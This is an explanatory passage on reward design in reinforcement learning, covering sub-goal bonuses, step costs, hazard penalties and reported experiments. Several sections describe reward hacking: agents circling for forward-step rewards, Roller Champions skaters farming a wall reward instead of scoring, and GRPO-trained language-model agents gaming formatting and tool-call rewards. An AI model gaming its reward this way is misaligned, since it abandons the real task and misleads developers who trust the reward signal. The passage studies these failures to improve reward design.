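With a reward only at the goal, the first sweep gives a positive value only to states one step away, and each later sweep extends the positive values one step further. The greedy policy therefore needs as many sweeps as there are steps from the start to the goal before it can reach the goal. With bonuses, it needs only as many sweeps as there are steps in the longest gap between one reward and the next, because it can follow the values from one bonus to another. In a maze with eight steps from start to goal, two well-placed bonuses cut the number of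 sweeps from eight to three.

The example grid needs ten sweeps without bonuses. A bonus for the key divides the route into gaps of four and six steps, so six sweeps are enough. Another bonus halfway between the key and the goal would reduce the number to four. Any further bonus after the key would save nothing, because the four steps from the start to the key would still be the longest gap. A designer who can add only a few bonuses should therefore use them to break up the longest stretch without a reward.

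A learning agent has the extra difficulty of finding the bonuses, which value iteration avoids. Shorter gaps help with this as well, because the agent is more likely to cross a short gap by chance. Zhai and colleagues tested Q-learning on two MiniGrid tasks in which the agent sees the whole grid. One is a maze with a single path, where the goal is worth 10 and each of several marked squares is worth 1. The other, 3-Door, has three routes to the goal, each blocked by locked doors. The goal is again worth 10, and each key the agent picks up or door it opens is worth 2. They trained 100 agents for each setting and tested each agent once:

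| Task | Training episodes | Successes with the goal reward only | Successes with bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-path maze | 18 | 6 of 100 | 59 of 100 |
| Single-path maze | 36 | 10 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| 3-Door | 40 | 3 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| 3-Door | 80 | 10 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| 3-Door | 160 | 74 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

They also found faster learning with DQN, A2C and PPO, using ten training runs for each. The gain therefore extends to agents that do not keep their Q-values in a table, and to agents that do not learn Q-values at all.

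### Bonuses on only some of the routes

When routes differ in their sub-goals, the agent may choose a longer one because it offers more bonuses. Zhai and colleagues prove a condition under which it still takes the shortest way to the goal. Let B be the reward at the goal and b the bonus. The goal is d steps away, the nearest bonus is d₁ steps away, and at least h steps separate any bonus from the next one or from the goal. If the goal is worth enough compared with the bonus, the main condition amounts to

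γᵈB > γᵈ¹(b + γʰB)

The left side represents going straight to the goal, and the right side represents collecting the nearest bonus and then reaching the goal as soon as the distances allow. For the checkpoint in the example grid, B = 1, d = 10, d₁ = 4 and h = 10, so the condition holds for any b below 0.183, the same threshold as in the direct calculation. The condition is not usually this precise, because it assumes the shortest possible distance from the bonus to the goal, and in a real grid the agent may have farther to go.

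A companion theorem covers places from which the agent can't reach the goal without passing another sub-goal. It guarantees that the agent heads for the nearest sub-goal, which makes learning fast. The guarantee holds only if the reward at the goal isn't too large, because otherwise the agent may do better by walking to a more distant sub-goal that starts a shorter route to the goal. The theorem requires γ + γʰ to be at most 1 and B/b to be below 1 / (1 − γʰ). With γ = 0.8 and bonuses at least ten steps apart, for instance, the reward at the goal must be less than about 1.12 times the bonus.

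This guarantee is too narrow for most small grids. With γ = 0.9, the bonuses would have to be at least 22 steps apart. Zhai and colleagues also state a range of rewards for the case where γ + γʰ is greater than 1, but its lower end is always above its upper end, so no reward satisfies it. They point out that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and that agents succeed under broader ones. For example, agents succeeded in their experiments with γ = 0.9, although the keys and doors were much closer together than 22 steps.

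One of those experiments shows the price of the faster learning. In the 4-Door task, the shortest route to the goal takes 12 steps and passes few doors, while a 24-step route offers more keys to pick up and more doors to open. Each key or door is again worth 2. Zhai and colleagues compared a reward of 10 at the goal with a reward of 1,000, using Q-learning with γ = 0.9:

| Training episodes | Average steps, goal worth 10 | Average steps, goal worth 1,000 |
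|---|---|---|
| 150 | 24.7 | 22.5 |
| 750 | 22.9 | 19.4 |
| 1,550 | 23.4 | 13.0 |
| 3,150 | 24.0 | 12.2 |

After 150 episodes, at least 99 of the 100 agents in each group reached the goal. One group went on to learn the shortest route, while the other settled on a route twice as long, a difference visible only in the number of steps.

The discounted rewards explain the difference. A goal worth 10 contributes 3.14 to the return by the short route and 0.89 by the long one, so the long route loses 2.25. But it offers 12 in bonuses instead of 4, and the extra bonuses make up for the loss even after discounting. With a goal worth 1,000, the long route loses about 225, which a few bonuses of 2 can't offset. Each bonus was worth 20% of the goal's reward when the goal was worth 10, and 0.2% when it was worth 1,000. DQN with γ = 0.8, and A2C and PPO with γ = 0.9, also took a longer route when the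 goal was worth 10 and the shortest when it was worth 1,000.

Even with the larger reward at the goal, the small bonuses first led the agents to take the long route, which was workable. The reward at the goal eventually led them to abandon it, but only after more than a thousand further episodes. If training had stopped after 150 episodes, increasing the reward at the goal would have made little difference to the route.

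Zhai and colleagues see the same division between one-time and repeatable events in the rewards that OpenAI used to train agents with PPO for Dota 2, a game in which two teams try to destroy each other's base. Winning earned 5, destroying a tower earned between 2.25 and 4.5, depending on the tower, and destroying barracks earned 6. Gaining gold and experience, which players do throughout the game, earned 0.006 and 0.002. Many of the large bonuses are for events on the way to winning, because a team has to destroy at least three towers before it can attack the enemy base. In many other tasks, a bonus greater than the reward for winning would be risky.

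### Rewarding the events that every success requires

A larger share of rewarded moves doesn't necessarily make a task easier. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) shows this with a small grid that has 101 possible moves, three of which lead to the goal and earn a reward. Removing up to four unrewarded moves raised the rewarded share from 2.97% to 3.09%, but an agent acting at random then reached the goal less often because some of the removed moves were useful. This counterexample doesn't measure how much the share usually matters, but it shows why counting rewards is a poor way to judge a reward design.

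They look instead at *bottlenecks*, the smallest sets of moves that separate the start from the goal. Every successful attempt must include at least one move from each bottleneck. In the example grid, unlocking the door is a bottleneck. A bottleneck has *zero-incentive dynamics* if none of its moves earns more than the ordinary reward for a step, which is usually 0. The agent has to get through it but receives no signal that doing so was useful.

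The experiments use the Laser Learning Environment, a grid world in which several agents have to work together to get past laser beams and reach exits. An agent can safely block a beam of its own colour so that the others can pass, but it dies if it walks into a beam of another colour. Collecting a gem or reaching an exit gives a reward of 1, and a death gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode. Crossing a laser gives no reward, although no agent can finish without doing it.

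Molinghen and Lenaerts trained teams of four agents on a map with three lasers. They compared five value-based methods, all trained with double deep Q-learning, a variant of DQN that is less prone to overestimating Q-values. VDN gives each agent its own Q-values and adds them up to get the team's Q-value. QMIX and QPLEX combine the agents' values in more complex ways. HAVEN and MASER try to identify useful sub-goals by themselves. HAVEN has a higher-level policy that assigns sub-goals to the agents, and MASER picks them out of past experience by their expected return.

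After 4 million steps, with 16 random seeds per method, the two methods that look for sub-goals did no better than VDN, which was already known to fail on this map. Molinghen and Lenaerts suspect that both methods can recognise a sub-goal only if reaching it has already led to some reward. When the researchers added one-time bonuses for crossing the lasers, all five methods learned to bring every agent to an exit. They added the bonuses through potential-based shaping, which was meant to keep the best policy the same.

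### How soon the bonus should follow the event

In a second experiment, Molinghen and Lenaerts varied only the delay between crossing a laser and receiving the bonus. They trained VDN for 300,000 steps on a smaller map with two lasers, using 30 random seeds per setting. Each agent's first crossing of each laser in an episode earned the whole team a bonus after a delay of 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 steps. Episodes lasted at most 28 steps. If time ran out while a bonus was still due, the program gave the team the bonus immediately, so longer delays did not mean fewer bonuses.

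The agents learned a good policy much faster with an immediate bonus than with none. Among the delayed bonuses, shorter delays led to better policies, even though each agent's input included a count of the steps since it had crossed each laser. This count showed that a bonus was coming, information that agents in ordinary grid worlds often lack.

The update rule suggests why a delay of a few steps matters. If the agent receives the bonus for the move that crosses the laser, one update raises the estimate for that move. If the bonus arrives four steps later, the first update raises the estimate for whatever move the agent made then, and it takes four more updates, in the right order, to raise the estimate for the crossing. Meanwhile, the agent learns from random samples of its experience, and its moves after a crossing vary from one episode to the next.

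The same applies to a bonus for the key in the example grid. If the program gives the bonus on the fourth step, the estimate for the pickup rises at once. If it gives the bonus on the eighth step, the agent may have walked towards the door, turned round or bumped into a wall, and those moves receive the credit first. In a simulation, the designer can usually avoid this by giving the bonus on the same step as the event. Delays are harder to avoid when a person must confirm that the agent has reached the sub-goal, or when the confirmation travels over a slow network. Molinghen and Lenaerts still expect recognition of a sub-goal to help when it comes a few steps late.

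## Charging for time, collisions and hazards

If a bonus is too large, an agent can keep collecting it instead of finishing the task, because that yields more reward. A penalty for every step may instead lead the agent to find a quick way to end the episode, and a heavy penalty for accidents may lead it to stay still.

### A step cost with lava nearby

Suppose the designer of the example grid adds a *step cost*, a small negative reward of −c on every time step, to make the agent hurry. Over the ten steps to the goal, the discounted penalties add up to c(1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9⁹) ≈ 6.51c, so going straight to the goal is worth 0.387 − 6.51c at the start. Waiting for ever is worth −10c. If the goal is the only way to end the episode, the step cost can't change the best behaviour, because finishing is better than waiting and a short route is better than a long one, however large c is.

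Now put lava two steps from the start. Entering it ends the episode with a penalty p, so the agent pays two step costs and then the penalty, which comes to −1.9c − 0.9p. The best behaviour depends on both numbers:

| Step cost c | Going to the goal | Entering the lava, p = 0 | Entering the lava, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.322 | −0.019 | −0.919 |
| 0.05 | 0.062 | −0.095 | −0.995 |
| 0.10 | −0.264 | −0.190 | −1.090 |
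| 0.30 | −1.567 | −0.570 | −1.470 |

Without a lava penalty, dying quickly in the lava becomes the best policy once the per-step penalty c exceeds about 0.084. With a lava penalty of p = 1, that threshold rises to about 0.28. If the per-step penalty is 1, the lava penalty must exceed about 4.7 for going to the goal to remain the best policy.

The threshold also depends on how far away the goal is, because a longer route means more charges and a more heavily discounted reward:

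| Steps to the goal | γ | Largest safe c, p = 0 | Largest safe c, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.084 | 0.279 |
| 50 | 0.9 | 0.0007 | 0.113 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.121 | 0.251 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.016 | 0.043 |

A penalty of 0.05 per step, with no penalty for lava, is therefore safe in the small grid but far too large in a bigger one. MiniGrid's own task reward avoids the problem by deducting for time only when the agent succeeds, so the agent gains nothing by dying early.

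### A rule for the size of the lava penalty

As the goal recedes, the largest safe step cost falls towards p/9 with γ = 0.9, and towards p/99 with γ = 0.99. At that limit, entering the lava costs exactly as much as wandering for ever. Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, turn this comparison into a general rule. If every ordinary state has the same reward, the rewards should satisfy

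lava < ordinary state / (1 − γ) < goal

The middle term is the discounted total reward for staying in ordinary states forever. In the example grid, the step penalty c also applies to the move into the lava, so the left half of the rule becomes p > 9c when γ = 0.9. The right half always holds in this grid. The designer can apply the rule without knowing the distances or how often the agent slips.

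The rule guarantees a policy that no other policy *dominates*. One policy dominates another if, at every point in time, it is at least as likely to have reached the goal and no more likely to have entered the lava, and it is strictly better on one of these at some point. Ranking the rewards in the right order doesn't guarantee this. Zhou and colleagues sampled 1,000 random rewards that ranked lava below ordinary states and ordinary states below the goal, for a small textbook grid in which the agent sometimes slips sideways. The best policy was dominated for 90.5% of these rewards. One such reward was −1 for lava, −0.9 for an ordinary state and 0 for the goal. With γ = 0.9, wandering for ever gives a total discounted reward of −9, so the agent has little reason to avoid lava, which gives −1.

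The rule is sufficient but stricter than necessary. A penalty of 0.05 per step with no lava penalty breaks it, yet going to the goal is still the best policy in the ten-step grid. During training, however, the agent may learn to head for the lava before it discovers that the goal is better. Until it has reached the goal, it has only experienced ending in the lava, which gives a return of −0.095 from the start, and wandering, which gives a return as low as −0.5.

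### When standing still is better than trying

A large penalty for lava does little harm to the best policy in a grid where the agent can always steer around the lava, but it becomes a problem when every route carries some risk.

Remove the step cost and the lava, and let the fifth step of the only route carry a 10% risk of ending the episode with a penalty P. An attempt is then worth

0.9 × 0.9⁹ − 0.1 × 0.9⁴ × P ≈ 0.349 − 0.0656P

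at the start, and standing still is worth 0. Once P exceeds about 5.3, the agent does best never to try. It would have reached the goal in nine attempts out of ten.

Refusing is correct if an accident really is that bad. Without discounting, the threshold would be 9, since the agent succeeds nine times for every accident. Discounting lowers it to 5.3 because the goal comes five steps after the hazard and loses more of its value. If a designer considers an accident seven times as bad as a success is good and sets P = 7, the designer would want the agent to try, but it stands still.

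Whether the agent freezes depends on the risk as well as the penalty. For a risk q on the fifth step, the threshold penalty is 0.9⁵ × (1 − q)/q, which is about 58 for a 1% risk and 0.59 for a 50% risk. A penalty that works in a low-risk grid may therefore make the agent freeze in a riskier one.

An agent that is still learning can freeze at a lower penalty. Suppose P = 3, which makes trying worth about 0.15, and the learning rate is 0.5. If the first crossing incurs the penalty, the estimate for that step drops from 0 to −1.5. Until the agent has reached the goal, a safe crossing only moves the estimate back towards 0, which is the estimate for staying put. The greedy policy therefore avoids the crossing, and the agent has to rely on random actions to get across and find the goal.

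A small step penalty counteracts this because standing still then also reduces the agent's reward. With c = 0.05, the threshold for P rises from 5.3 to about 8.2. With c = 0.01, the hazard penalty should be above 0.09 to satisfy the rule of Zhou and colleagues, and below about 5.9 so that the agent still tries. Their rule gives no upper limit because a policy of never moving never leads to an accident, so no policy that takes the risk can dominate it.

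### Traps that don't end the episode

Some hazards, such as a staircase that an indoor robot can fall down, leave the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* (Koenig and Liu, 2002) studies tasks where reaching the goal matters most and speed comes second. It shows that with a penalty on every action and no discounting, the best plan is guaranteed to reach the goal if any plan can. With discounting, neither a penalty per action nor a reward at the goal gives this guarantee.

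For example, suppose the agent can choose between a safe route of 20 steps and a route of 10 steps with a 10% chance of getting stuck for good:

| Reward | Safe route | Risky route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at the goal, γ = 0.9 | 0.135 | 0.349 | Risky |
| −1 per step, γ = 0.9 | −8.78 | −6.86 | Risky |
| −1 per step, no discounting | −20 | −∞ | Safe |

With discounting, the total time penalty for being stuck for ever is only 10, so the agent accepts the risk to save ten steps. Without discounting, the total has no limit. However, a time limit on episodes makes the risky route preferable again. If every episode stops after 100 steps, the average time penalty on the risky route is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19, slightly less than on the safe one. An explicit penalty for getting stuck would make the agent choose the safe route.

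### Bumping into walls

In the example grid, an agent that walks into a wall stays where it is. With γ = 0.9, the wasted step already reduces the return by 10%, and the shortest route contains no collisions. Adding a penalty w for each collision therefore doesn't change the best policy, however large w is. The penalty helps early in training by lowering the estimated value of walking into the wall before the agent has found the goal.

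This changes if the agent can't fully control its movements. Suppose a robot has a 10% chance of scraping the wall on each of the first six steps of the shortest route, without losing time. The expected penalty is about 0.47w. Taking a route that stays clear of the wall but is two steps longer lowers the return by about 0.074 before penalties, so the robot takes it once w exceeds about 0.16. If the only route runs beside the wall for all ten steps, the robot's best choice is to stay still once w exceeds about 0.59.

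The detour may be right for a real robot that could dent the wall. In a simulation, a designer who adds the penalty only to speed up learning should check that it hasn't lengthened the route.

### Illegal actions and a penalty of 50

An illegal action is one the current situation doesn't allow, such as trying to open a door when none is in front of the agent. If the attempt has no effect, it wastes a step as a collision does, and a penalty again mainly gives the agent an early signal. The penalty should apply only where the action is illegal, because the same action may be necessary elsewhere.

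Mehri Shervedani, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Plan in Human-Robot Collaboration*, used a very large penalty of this kind to train a DQN agent. The agent controls the conversation and gestures of a robot that helps a person find an object at home. Checking a location with the person before they have mentioned one, for instance, is illegal. The training rewards were:

| Event | Reward |
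|---|---|
| Ordinary turn | −1 |
| Finding the object | +2 |
| Reaching 20 turns without success | −2 |
| Illegal action | −50 |

Without discounting, a legal conversation that fails after 20 turns earns −21, so the penalty for one illegal action is more than twice the loss from the worst legal conversation. A success on the sixth turn earns −5 + 2 = −3. Since even good conversations have a negative return, an agent that could hang up without penalty would do best to hang up at once. This agent could not hang up, so its best legal strategy was to find the object quickly.

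The agent learned poorly from the rewards alone. Before using DQN, Mehri Shervedani and colleagues trained the network to imitate what human helpers had done in recorded conversations. After 10,000 episodes, an agent without this pretraining had still not reached the pretrained agent's starting performance.

They then tested the trained agent on a real robot with 12 adults in 75 trials. It succeeded in 96% of the trials and took an average of 6.3 turns. Most of its inappropriate responses followed perception errors or mistakes by the person, and only 15.2% came from the learned policy. The experiment shows that an agent with a −50 penalty can work well, but it didn't compare that penalty with others, and the imitation makes it hard to tell how much the penalty contributed. Any penalty above 21 would have made one illegal action worse than a complete failure.

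### A charge per step or a reward at the goal

A designer who wants the shortest route can pay 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere, or charge 1 per step until the agent arrives. If only the goal ends the episode, the two rewards agree on the best policy for any γ below 1. With γ = 0.9,

return with the charge = −10 + 9 × return with the goal reward

For the ten-step route, this gives −10 + 9 × 0.387 ≈ −6.51. With discounting, the charge therefore adds no preference for speed that the goal reward doesn't already create. It matters when there is no discounting, as in Sutton and Barto's maze.

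The choice has a much larger effect on learning. Earlier researchers had concluded that Q-learning without prior knowledge could need exponentially many steps to find a goal unless they added extra machinery to it. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that changing the reward or the initial estimates was enough. Koenig (1997), in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*, sets out the results for a world with n states:

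| Reward | Initial Q-values | Steps to reach the goal for the first time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at the goal | 0 | At least exponential in n, on average |
| −1 per step | 0 | At most proportional to n³ |
| 1 at the goal | 1 | At most proportional to n³ |

The theorems assume that an action always has the same effect in the same state, that the learning rate is 1 and that the agent always takes the action with the highest estimated value. They describe the hardest worlds of each size.

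In the first case, the agent moves at random until it finds the goal. In a corridor where one action moves it forward and the other sends it back to the start, the agent takes an average of 2,046 steps to make ten correct moves in a row, and about 2.1 million to make twenty. An ordinary corridor is far easier because a wrong move takes the agent back only one step. Getting through 60 states at random takes an average of 3,540 steps.

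In both of the faster cases, the initial estimates are too high, so trying an action lowers its estimate and the agent turns to actions it hasn't tried. The third case shows that the benefit doesn't come from negative rewards as such.

Even the faster cases can be slow. *Exploration with and without a Map* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) describes a world where the agent can jump back from any state to any earlier one. In the worst case, any method without prior knowledge tries every backward move before the one that leads forward, so it needs (n³ − n)/6 steps to reach the goal, where n is the number of states. With 60 states, that is 35,990 steps.

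### Tests of the step charge

Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, compared the rewards in an ordinary corridor of 60 states, using Q-learning with a table of estimates and γ = 0.95. They counted how often the action with the highest estimate was the right one. They also calculated the *action gap*, the difference between the Q-values of the best action and the next best:

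| Reward per step | Reward at the goal | Action gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0024 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.0485 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.0509 |

The agents with a step charge learned faster than those with only a goal reward. The theory explains why the step charge would help, but this corridor isn't one of the exponentially hard worlds. The step charge also made the action gap 20 times as large. Multiplying the goal reward by 20 would produce the same gap, but the agent would still have nothing to learn from before its first success. The comparison doesn't show how much of the faster learning came from the larger gap and how much came from the earlier feedback.

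Sowerby and colleagues also tried sub-goals at every third state. Reducing the penalty at these states from 1 to 0.7 made learning slower than a penalty of 1 everywhere and a reward of 1 at the goal. Rewards that increased towards the goal made learning faster.

In the small textbook grid with lava, the usual rewards are −0.04 per step, 1 at the goal and −1 for lava. An optimisation program instead chose −0.0223, 0.6119 and −1, which raised the number of correct actions in 100,000 steps from 83,666 to 88,364, averaged over 100 runs. With γ = 0.95, both sets of rewards satisfy the rule that lava should be worse than wandering for ever, so the improvement was in learning speed. The program needed a description of the grid and the desired policy to choose these rewards.

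Later experiments with PPO suggest that agents can learn faster when the step penalty isn't uniform. Zhou and colleagues reduced the penalty as the agent made progress. With γ = 0.9, their formula could give penalties in the ratio 111 to 11 to 1 for steps before the key, between the key and the door, and after the door, with 0 at the goal. The agent gains nothing by picking up the key repeatedly, because no reward is positive and every extra step adds to the total penalty.

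Zhou and colleagues trained PPO agents on three MiniGrid tasks, an empty room, four connected rooms and DoorKey, with 30 random seeds per setting. Agents with the decreasing charge learned faster on all three tasks than agents that received −1 on every step and 1 at the goal. This is unsurprising, because the decreasing charge gives the agent more information about the task. The comparison didn't include agents with only a goal reward, so it doesn't test whether Koenig's result extends to PPO. On the four-room task, learning got worse with more than five levels, which they attribute to scaling the rewards to between −1 and 0, because this left the highest levels almost indistinguishable.

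A larger penalty sometimes helps too. In *Effects of Sparse Rewards of Different Magnitudes in the Speed of Learning*, Vargas, Andjelic and Barati Farimani (2020) trained a simulated robot arm with DDPG, an algorithm for continuous movements that learns both Q-values and a policy. Training also reused failed attempts as examples of reaching other goals. The arm normally received −1 per step until it reached the goal. Adding a further −5 at random on about half of those steps gave the best success rate of the settings tested, but adding it more often gave worse results. Every episode lasted 60 steps, so the arm couldn't avoid penalties by ending an episode early. All the training runs used the same random seed, so the exact optimum is unreliable.

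### Charging a tutor for the student's time

When a task has two aims, the size of a time charge also determines how much of one aim the agent will give up for the other. *Simulated Human Learning in a Dynamic, Partially-Observed, Time-Series Environment* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) varied this size for a DQN agent that tutors simulated students. The agent earned reward for a student's grade and for a pass. At every stage of the course, it also earned K times the share of the student's time that it left free. Each tutoring session therefore reduced the free-time reward, even though the formula contains no negative reward.

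They compared the agent with two fixed policies, never helping and tutoring until the student's estimated mastery reached a limit such as 85%. In these tests, the tutor could see the student's actual mastery:

| K | Pass rate, DQN | Pass rate, no help | Pass rate, tutoring to a limit | Reward, DQN | Reward, no help | Reward, tutoring to a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 98.6% | 80.8% | 99.6% | 0.940 | 0.800 | 0.941 |
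| 0.01 | 98.4% | 81.1% | 99.4% | 0.999 | 0.901 | 1.003 |
| 0.02 | 97.7% | 80.0% | 99.7% | 1.067 | 0.994 | 1.067 |
| 0.05 | 95.3% | 82.5% | 99.4% | 1.318 | 1.309 | 1.255 |

As K rose from 0.0001 to 0.05, the agent's reward increased, but so did the share of students who failed, from 1.4% to 4.7%. At the highest setting, a fixed policy of never helping students earned more reward than one of tutoring them up to a limit, although about 17 more students in every 100 failed. The DQN agent earned slightly more than either policy by helping some students and leaving others more free time.

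The reward rises steadily, partly because a larger K gives more reward for the same free time, so rewards in different rows are not comparable. A designer who looked only at the reward would see improvement, and would need the pass rate to see what the agent gave up.

The smaller changes in the pass rate mean little, because DQN training was unstable and Jiang and colleagues chose the best version of the agent from different points in training, partly by its pass rate. The drop at K = 0.05 is larger and fits the incentives. The simple tutoring rule still passed more students than DQN at every setting, and it earned clearly less reward only at the highest setting.

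### A penalty for moves that are hard to undo

A designer can penalise any move that is difficult to reverse, instead of listing hazards by hand. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Connectivity to Rewards* with two-level agents, in which one level chose sub-goals and the other tried to reach them. A neural network estimated how easily the agent could get from one state to another, and the agent received a penalty when it moved to a state that the network estimated was easier to reach than to return from.

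The researchers tested the penalty on simulated robots with continuous movements, so the results don't come from DQN or a grid world. They added it to four learning methods that already used the network's other shaping rewards, with ten runs for each combination. The changes in the table are averages over the four methods:

| Task | Methods that did better with the penalty | Average change |
|---|---|---|
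| U-shaped maze | 0 of 4 | −4.5 percentage points |
| W-shaped maze | 0 of 4 | −4.5 percentage points |
| Collecting objects | 1 of 4 | −0.13 objects |
| Getting past a movable block | 3 of 4 | +4.3 percentage points |
| Crossing terrain with a cliff | 2 of 4 | −0.3 percentage points |
| Pushing an object with an arm | 3 of 4 | +4.3 percentage points |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the penalty tends to help where moves are hard to reverse and can restrict exploration where they aren't. The mazes and the two pushing tasks fit this explanation. The other two tasks fit less well, since climbing back up a cliff is much harder than falling down it, and moving collected objects back is difficult. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

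The example grid suggests another reason for mixed results. Every successful route requires unlocking the door, which may be hard to undo. A penalty for irreversible moves would then apply to unlocking the door as well as to falling into a trap, and a large enough penalty would again make standing still the best policy.

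## Rewarding basic actions

Penalizing every step gives the agent a reason to end the episode, while rewarding every step gives it a reason to keep going. The riskiest version rewards a type of action, such as stepping forward, regardless of what it achieves. An agent must find the key before it can repeatedly collect a bonus for it, but it can collect a reward for stepping forward from the start of the episode to the end. The agent also learns very little from this reward, because a step towards the key earns as much as a step away from it.

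### The forward-step reward

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a large language model write reward functions for MiniGrid tasks, then used those functions to train PPO agents with γ = 0.99. One function for DoorKey-8×8 gave the agent a reward of 0.02 for every forward step. The agent earned a high training reward by walking in circles and reached the goal in only about 5% of episodes. Agents trained without shaping reached the goal in 2.3% of episodes, and agents trained with a hand-written shaping reward reached it in 100%.

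Wang and colleagues don't print this function or give the shape of the circle. Suppose the agent walks round the edge of a three-by-three block of squares, which takes eight forward steps and four turns. Two thirds of its actions then earn the payment, and circling for ever is worth about

(2/3 × 0.02) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 1.33

Suppose the shortest route to the goal takes 21 actions, 14 of them forward steps, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. At the start, the discounted value of the goal reward is 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82, and the rewards for forward steps add about 0.25. Taking this route is therefore worth about 1.07, clearly less than circling. MiniGrid's deduction for time widens the gap slightly.

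Like the agent that earned 0.05 for every step with the key, this one does best to turn away even on the square in front of the goal, where stepping forward earns 1.02 and circling about 1.3. If the route and the circle contain the same share of forward steps, the length of the route drops out of the comparison, and only the payment, that share and the discount factor matter:

| γ | Circling for ever, at 0.02 per forward step | Finishing in 21 steps | Payment above which circling is better |
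|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.167 |
| 0.99 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.015 |
| 0.999 | 13.33 | 1.26 | 0.0015 |

The same 0.02 reward leaves the best policy unchanged when γ = 0.9 but ruins it when γ = 0.99. The agent may also find a loop that yields even more than the circle. If the function also rewards blocked steps, the agent can push against a wall forever, as in the example by Zhai and colleagues, for a discounted return of 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2.

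A reward below the threshold makes finishing the best policy, but the agent still has to discover that. At 0.01 per forward step, circling is worth 0.67 and finishing 0.94. An agent that has never reached the goal has only received the forward rewards. In Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.5, its first forward step raises an action-value estimate from 0 to 0.005, and later updates build on earlier estimates as it keeps walking.

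### Skaters that stopped scoring

Iskander, Alonso and colleagues at the games company Ubisoft had met the same problem several years earlier. *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (2020) describes how they trained PPO agents for a three-a-side skating game by having them play one another. In the game, a team has to carry the ball through a series of checkpoints before it can score. The agents received a reward of 2 for each point scored and smaller rewards for passing checkpoints.

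The developers also wanted the agents to skate on the arena's walls, so they added a reward for it. The reward rose with the agent's height on the wall, up to 0.003, and only the agent carrying the ball could receive it. The agents learned to collect this reward and quickly unlearned how to score.

An agent must collect the maximum wall reward of 0.003 about 667 times to match a single point, which is worth 2. Whether collecting the wall reward is worth more than scoring depends on the discount factor, which Iskander and colleagues don't report. With γ = 0.99, collecting the maximum at every decision forever is worth 0.3, which is more than the discounted value of a point only if the point is at least about 190 decisions away. With γ = 0.999, it is worth 3, more than a point scored immediately. Iskander and colleagues attribute the failure to the wall reward being more immediate.

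A reward for passing the ball failed in the same way. But when the developers removed both rewards, the agents consistently learned to skate on the walls to avoid opponents and to make coordinated passes. Both moves helped them score, so the rewards for checkpoints and points were enough to teach them.

These results come from PPO. The arithmetic of the returns also applies to DQN, but the experimental evidence is weaker. *CoupVisor* (Huynh, 2026) trained DQN on simulated games of Coup, a card game about bluffing. DQN was first rewarded for gaining coins, keeping cards and matching the recorded move, and it did worse than an agent that imitated recorded players. Huynh then changed the reward to 1 for each move that matched the eventual winner's, and DQN did best. But Huynh also extended training from 100 to 1,000 episodes, and measured success by the training reward rather than by games won.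 The second reward was also still given for individual moves, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether rewarding individual moves is safe.

### Formatting and tool calls

Developers often reward language models for basic actions such as searching the web or calling other programs. Many use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO. GRPO samples several attempts at the same question, scores each one, and makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely.

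In *QuarkMedSearch*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train an agent that answers difficult medical questions by searching online. When they rewarded correct answers and correct formatting separately, the formatting score rose steadily while correctness fluctuated without improving. The agent learned to rush out an answer before it reached its length limit, even if the answer was wrong, because correct formatting still earned some reward. It could collect the formatting reward only once per question, so it couldn't repeat an action endlessly for more. But as with the forward steps, it could earn the reward without making progress on the task.

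Lin and colleagues note that this happened even though formatting made up only a small part of the reward. The reason may be that GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight attempts at a question are wrong, and four of them earn 0.1 for formatting. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.05, so the well-formatted attempts get an adjusted score of +1 and the others get −1. The adjusted scores would be the same if formatting earned 0.001, so shrinking the formatting reward makes no difference on questions the agent can't yet answer.

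They fixed this by giving a reward of 1 for a correct, well-formatted answer, 0.8 for a correct answer with faulty formatting, and 0 for any wrong answer. Correctness and formatting then improved together.

In *OpenReward*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested the same fix on a reward for tool use. Their agent, also trained with GRPO, decides which of two long answers is better and can search for evidence first. When they rewarded only correct judgments, the agent avoided searching and its accuracy fell. When they also rewarded suitable tool calls, whether or not the judgment was correct, it searched excessively. Rewarding those calls only when the judgment was correct prevented the excessive searching, and doubling this reward did not significantly change accuracy.

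An agent may overuse an action that isn't directly rewarded if the action carries no penalty and sometimes leads to a reward. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a chemistry agent with GRPO and rewarded it for the share of the necessary tool calls that it made. The reward didn't penalize extra calls and ignored the final answer. The agent made 18.33 calls per question, about half of them repeats, when an average of 3.15 were needed. In 97% of episodes it reached its limit without answering. Once the reward also depended on how many of the agent's calls were necessary, it made 3.06 calls per question and always finished.

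### What the remedies cost

A designer can pay for the result of a move instead of the move itself, limit the total payment, or pay only if the agent succeeds. Applied to the forward-step reward of 0.02, with γ = 0.99 and the 21-step route, the remedies give these returns:

| What earns 0.02 | Circling for ever | Going straight to the goal | Best behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every forward step | 1.33 | 1.07 | Never finish |
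| Every forward step, paid on reaching the goal | 0 | 1.05 | Finish after about 24 steps |
| The first 50 forward steps | 0.71 | 1.07 | Finish after about 75 steps |
| The first 14 forward steps | 0.25 | 1.07 | Go straight to the goal |
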